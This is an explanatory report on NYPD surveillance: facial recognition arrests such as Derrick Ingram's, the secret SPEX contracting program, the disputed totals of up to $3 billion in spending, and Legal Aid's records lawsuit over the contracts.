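The groups do not give the error rate that they say led the NYPD to stop tracking accuracy in 2015, or explain how the department measured it. According to the revision history in the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department updated its section on disparate impacts in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology." Both accounts could be true. The software may have improved greatly since 2015, but the NYPD would still need to track its own searches to know how often they point to the wrong person.

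In April 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after using facial recognition in a public lewdness investigation. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

### Derrick Ingram

The best-known case of the NYPD using facial recognition on a 2020 protester, that of Derrick Ingram, became public without a records lawsuit. Ingram co-founded Warriors in the Garden, a nonviolent activist group. Police accused him of injuring an officer's hearing by shouting into her ear through a megaphone at a Manhattan protest on June 14, 2020. He denied assaulting anyone.

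On August 7, officers in riot gear, backed by helicopters, surrounded Ingram's home. An NYPD spokesperson said they were trying to arrest him for assaulting an officer, according to BuzzFeed News' *Dozens Of NYPD Officers Swarmed The Home Of A BLM Protester*. Ingram streamed the standoff live on Instagram. *The Room Where It Happened* (Green, 2021) reports that the officers left after about five hours without arresting him and that he turned himself in the next day.

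Journalists learned about the facial recognition search because a camera caught an officer outside the apartment holding a page with Ingram's photo, labeled as a lead report from the NYPD's Facial Identification Section. Blavity's *NYPD raids home of BLM protester after tracking him down* reports that the department confirmed it had used the software and called it "a limited investigative tool." The photo came from Ingram's social media, according to the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Warns of NYPD Surveillance Technology, Potential for Misuse*. Mayor Bill de Blasio indicated that the technology had no place at protests.

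A week after the standoff, S.T.O.P. (2020) condemned the search and wrote that facial recognition had "sparked" the raid. Police notes that emerged later in the criminal case suggest that the investigation began with an Instagram search. The officer who accused Ingram had found photos of him after her boyfriend searched a Black Lives Matter hashtag, according to Gothamist's *Black activist targeted military style NYPD siege files federal lawsuit*. She passed a photo to a sergeant, who opened an investigation and began following Ingram's social media. Facial recognition may then have helped police identify him from the photo, but the available accounts do not establish exactly when they used it.

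Police initially accused Ingram of felony assault, and the charge was later reduced to a misdemeanor. The court dismissed the case in May 2021 because prosecutors had taken too long to bring it to trial. Ingram sued in federal court that November, alleging that police had relied on fabricated evidence and besieged his home in retaliation for his activism. The NYPD declined to answer Gothamist's questions about why it had used facial recognition. No outcome of Ingram's suit appears to have been published.

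Ingram's lawyer was Alyssa Isidoridy, according to Gothamist and *Black Activist Allegedly Targeted In NYPD Raid Files Federal Lawsuit* (Black America Web, 2021). S.T.O.P. commented on his case but did not claim to represent him. The findings published in 2025 do not mention him, although the siege took place within the period Amnesty's request covered.

### S.T.O.P.'s clients

S.T.O.P. represented Amnesty International USA in the suit over the 2020 protests. An organization does not need to have been under surveillance to request records under FOIL, so the suit did not require a protester as a plaintiff. It sought documents and legal fees, and could not have won compensation for anyone the police had watched. The case list on S.T.O.P.'s website does not name any individual 2020 protester as a client.

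Other lawyers won the major settlements for people police mistreated at the demonstrations. Several private firms brought *Sow v. City of New York*, a class action that settled for more than $13 million, according to SITU Research's *Protesters win record $13 million-plus settlement* (2023). The Legal Aid Society and the NYCLU represented the protesters who settled *Payne v. de Blasio* for $512,000, according to Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid, NYCLU Secure over $500k Settlement for Clients Brutalized by NYPD* (2024).

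S.T.O.P. has represented individuals against the NYPD in a different case. In 2018, before he founded the group, Cahn helped file a class action for women whom police had forced to remove their religious head coverings after arresting them. The suit led the department to allow the coverings in mugshots. S.T.O.P. and its co-counsel later won a $17.5 million settlement for at least 3,600 people, who were each to receive between $7,000 and $13,000.

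## What is known about the NYPD's hidden surveillance spending, and did the lawsuits reveal it?

The best-known figure for the NYPD's hidden surveillance spending is nearly $3 billion, and it did not come from a lawsuit. S.T.O.P. and the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, announced it after the city comptroller answered their records requests with heavily redacted contracts. Legal Aid alone had already sued the NYPD for the full records in 2021. It eventually won, but by the end of November 2025 the department had handed over fewer than 600 of roughly 165,000 pages.

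### How the Special Expense program worked

From 2007 to 2020, the NYPD bought some of its technology through the Special Expense program (SPEX), outside the city's public contracting process. A Legal Aid Society timeline traces the program to a March 2007 agreement between the NYPD and the comptroller (who oversees city contracts), the Mayor's Office of Contract Services, the Department of Investigation and the Office of Management and Budget. The agreement let the NYPD conceal which companies it hired, what it bought and how much it paid.

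The other agencies had only a limited view of the purchases. The Department of Investigation checked whether it had ever investigated a vendor. The comptroller received contracts only after the NYPD had redacted them. The NYPD kept complete copies on paper in a restricted area of its offices.

SPEX ended because of the POST Act. On July 30, 2020, two weeks after the mayor signed the law, Comptroller Scott Stringer told the NYPD that he would withdraw from the agreement, since the law would remove much of the reason for secrecy. His withdrawal took effect on August 27. At least one SPEX contract, for security cameras, ran until 2024.

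### The NYPD's case for secrecy

The NYPD believed that public bidding would reveal its new tools and make them less effective. According to the New York City Council's *Committee Report* (2017), the department similarly argued against the POST Act that criminals and terrorists who knew what equipment the police had could find ways to evade it. Government Technology's *Court Orders NYPD to Disclose Surveillance Tech Contracts* reports that the department described SPEX spending as vital to public safety, especially to fighting terrorism.

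Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber defended the program before the City Council in February 2025. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Inquiry into NYPD's special expense purchase contracts (SPEC agreements)* (2025), he said the comptroller and others had known about the process and the rules at the time allowed the contracts to be non-public. Jerome Greco, head of Legal Aid's digital forensics unit, told the same hearing that the NYPD had been hiding the contracts and that any suggestion otherwise was "absolutely false". citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's lack of transparency on surveillance contracts* (2025) quotes him as saying the department had deceived council members too.

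Gerber's point was that officials knew the program existed, while Greco's was that the public could not see what the contracts said. Greco also noted that the NYPD keeps digital records on homicides, rapes and confidential informants, yet considered these contracts too sensitive to digitize.

The safety argument is stronger for some details than for others. Someone trying to avoid a phone tracker could use its technical specifications, and might be able to infer from quantities how widely the police can deploy it. The total price of a ten-year-old contract seems less likely to help.

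### Three totals

S.T.O.P. and Legal Aid announced three totals in 15 months:

| Date | Total | What the groups included |
|---|---|---|
| August 10, 2021 | More than $159 million | Contracts going back up to ten years |
| September 14, 2021 | More than $277 million | The earlier contracts and others released over the following month |
| November 14, 2022 | Nearly $3 billion | An expanded set of contracts, including more than $400 million for the Domain Awareness System |

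The $159 million figure was public a year before the groups released the contracts. In July 2020, S.T.O.P. (2020) welcomed Stringer's decision and wrote that the NYPD had been able to label $159 million in contracts as "special expenses." CAIR-NY (2020), a Muslim civil rights group, described the same sum as a budget line that "includes surveillance expenditures," which suggests that some of the money paid for other things. By August 2021, S.T.O.P. (2021) described the full $159 million as spending on secret surveillance equipment. The groups may have reused the earlier figure instead of adding up the contracts.

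S.T.O.P. (2021) said the figure rose to $277 million because of newly released contracts. This fits with the comptroller's release of records in batches at the time.

The third total is about ten times the second, and S.T.O.P. (2022) did not explain the increase or break the total down by company or year. The comptroller kept releasing records until April 2022, so later batches could account for much of the increase. The $400 million for the Domain Awareness System would cover only about 15% of the $2.7 billion difference.

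The way the groups counted could also have affected their total. For example, the NYPD ordered $610,791 worth of phone-tracking technology and maintenance from the Harris Corporation in 2009, then added to the order in 2011, bringing it to $697,180. Adding the two figures would count the original $610,791 twice. There is no evidence that S.T.O.P. and Legal Aid made this mistake, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a breakdown.

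It is also unclear whether the NYPD spent the full $3 billion. WCBS 880's *NYPD spent $3 billion on surveillance contracts but lacks transparency* treats the figure as money spent over 12 years, while Government Technology describes it as the estimated value of the department's contracts. A contract can set a maximum that the buyer never reaches. Legal Aid requested payment records as well as contracts, according to Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Secures Ruling* (2023), so the full files could help show how much the department spent.

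The contracts may not all have been for surveillance. In *Matter of Legal Aid Socy. v Records Access Officer* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2025), Justice Moulton described SPEX purchases more broadly, as "technology and surveillance products and services." One contract that the NYPD has since released covers a "Facility Camera System," a name that suggests ordinary building security.

### The Domain Awareness System

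The Domain Awareness System, which the NYPD bought from Microsoft, combines tens of thousands of camera feeds with police databases. In November 2022, S.T.O.P. reported that the system had cost more than $400 million "in recent years," but its web page *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act* gives the cost as over $1 billion. Both could be right if the larger figure covers the system's whole history.

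On either figure, the system accounts for only part of the $3 billion, which S.T.O.P. uses for all SPEX contracts.

### How the groups obtained the contracts

After the POST Act passed, S.T.O.P. and Legal Aid filed separate FOIL requests with the comptroller, and later worked together. They threatened to sue if he withheld the records, but did not need to sue. He sent Legal Aid the first batch on May 24, 2021.

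The release resulted from both the POST Act, which led the comptroller to leave the secrecy agreement, and records requests, which then made him search his files and release what he had. ID Tech Wire's *Privacy watchdogs sound alarm about secret NYPD surveillance fund* credits a records request, whereas Cahn, in *We Uncovered Millions in NYPD Spying Expenses*, told S.T.O.P. supporters that the release was possible "thanks to" the POST Act.

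He could release only the versions the NYPD had given him. Greco told the City Council that some contracts did not show the vendor's name or the amount. Others hid what technology the department had bought. The $3 billion total could therefore be too low, because it may leave out contracts with no visible price, or too high, because it may include contracts for hidden products that had nothing to do with surveillance.

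S.T.O.P.'s own litigation has produced a much narrower spending figure, the $5 million for facial recognition in the Amnesty records. In August 2021, Cahn had already put the cost of that technology at more than $10 million, but he did not say which years that covered. S.T.O.P. asked the NYPD for its facial recognition spending in December 2022, a month after announcing the $3 billion total, and that request became part of its suit over delays.

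### The NYPD's reply and the inspector general

When the $3 billion figure came out, an NYPD spokesperson called the groups' concerns "baseless," according to WCBS 880. The spokesperson cited a November 3, 2022, report by the inspector general for the NYPD, which found that the department had complied with the POST Act's requirement to publish a policy for each technology.

The inspector general's office is part of the New York City Department of Investigation, one of the agencies that signed the 2007 SPEX agreement. The office's report was its first under the POST Act, according to the department's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022).

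The inspector general's findings were less favorable than the NYPD's reply implied. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspector general found the department had "largely complied," but that its policies were too vague for a full analysis of how it used its tools. The NYPD's approach could let it deploy a new device, such as the Digidog robot, without telling City Hall.

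The spokesperson's answer also did not address the surveillance spending. The department could publish every policy the POST Act requires and still keep its old contracts secret.

In May 2024 the *New York Daily News* covered another report on the NYPD's compliance under the headline *NYPD still not following public disclosure law on high-tech surveillance gadgets*, which Owen reposted. The NYPD has maintained that it complies with the law. In April 2025 the City Council passed an amendment on the Department of Investigation's reporting under the Act.

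### Legal Aid's lawsuit

Legal Aid asked the NYPD for all its SPEX records on October 29, 2020. The request listed the same kinds of documents that a 2010 agreement required the department to keep. The NYPD still refused in March 2021, claiming that Legal Aid had not described the records well enough for anyone to search for them. It rejected an appeal on April 5, adding that reviewing so many paper records by hand would be too burdensome.

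Legal Aid sued in July 2021 (index number 156967/2021) and was the only petitioner. The law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe represented it on appeal. Citymeetings.nyc's summary of Greco's testimony can give the impression that S.T.O.P. was also involved, because it says both groups fought for the contracts for more than four years.

The NYPD argued that the case was moot because Legal Aid already had the comptroller's copies. Justice Lyle Frank of the Supreme Court, New York County, disagreed in *Legal Aid Socy. v Records Access Officer* (2023) because the comptroller did not have all the original, unredacted documents. Legal Aid had also pointed out that some redactions were more than 15 years old and might no longer be necessary.

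Frank held a hearing on the burden in July 2023. The NYPD's only witness was Kevin Murtagh, the department attorney who had overseen SPEX. He testified that the records filled about 60 banker's boxes and that only he and one colleague had the expertise to review them. He said the review would take years even with three or four more attorneys.

Frank accepted that the files were large and contained sensitive information, but he found that Murtagh had not explained his estimate. On October 26, 2023, he ordered the NYPD to make its "best efforts" to release records every three months, starting by the end of March 2024. He did not set a minimum number of pages or a final deadline. The NYPD appealed and released nothing in the meantime.

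Five appellate judges unanimously upheld Frank's order on February 6, 2025. By then the NYPD had dropped its claim that Legal Aid's request was unclear. Moulton criticized the "vacuousness" of that claim, since the department kept all the SPEX contract files in one place.

The judges rejected the burden argument because Murtagh's evidence was too vague. He did not say how many contracts there were, or roughly how many pages contained information the law allowed the NYPD to withhold. He mentioned confidentiality clauses in some contracts without explaining what they covered. He also did not explain why the department couldn't train more employees to do the review, or hire an outside company under a nondisclosure agreement.

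Moulton also faulted the NYPD for ignoring the "seismic shift" caused by the POST Act. The department had by then published policies on 37 technologies, so it could no longer treat their existence as secret. But a general policy on facial recognition doesn't reveal everything in a contract for a particular product, and the ruling still allows the NYPD to redact details that FOIL protects.

The judges did not see the number of pages as an obstacle. They cited a 2024 ruling in which another appeals court ordered the state police to release disciplinary records despite the agency's claim that it would have to review 440,000 pages. The state police had estimated that the review would take one full-time employee more than 22 years.

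### What the NYPD has released

Two weeks after the ruling, Gerber told the City Council that the NYPD would comply. By late May, Legal Aid had received neither records nor a schedule it considered reasonable, so it asked the court to put the case back on its calendar. The department then agreed to begin quarterly releases on August 1.

It sent the first 470 pages on August 5, and Legal Aid published them on November 13 (Legal Aid Society, *Legal Aid Launches Public Webpage on NYPD’s Secretive Surveillance Tech Contracts*, 2025). The pages cover purchases of phone-tracking, facial recognition and iris-scanning technology from Harris, ComnetiX, DataWorks Plus and MorphoTrak. Powelson found in *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* that the NYPD bought more phone-tracking equipment, upgrades and maintenance from Harris in 2013 for over $1.2 million.

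The NYPD redacted some names, items, prices and quantities. Legal Aid considers some of these redactions unjustified and has challenged them with the department.

The second batch, on November 25, contained 101 pages about a camera contract with SecureWatch24 that ran from 2019 to 2024. In an accompanying letter, the company said it would claim trade secret protection for details including its prices, part numbers and quantities. If the NYPD accepts such claims, even the complete files may not show how much it paid for each product.

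Together, the two batches amount to about 0.3% of the 165,000 pages. At that quarterly rate, the NYPD would need more than 140 years to finish. Legal Aid's timeline lists no later batch. The department told Powelson that the work is slow because specialized staff must check thousands of pages for sensitive information about how it protects the city from terrorism and violent crime.
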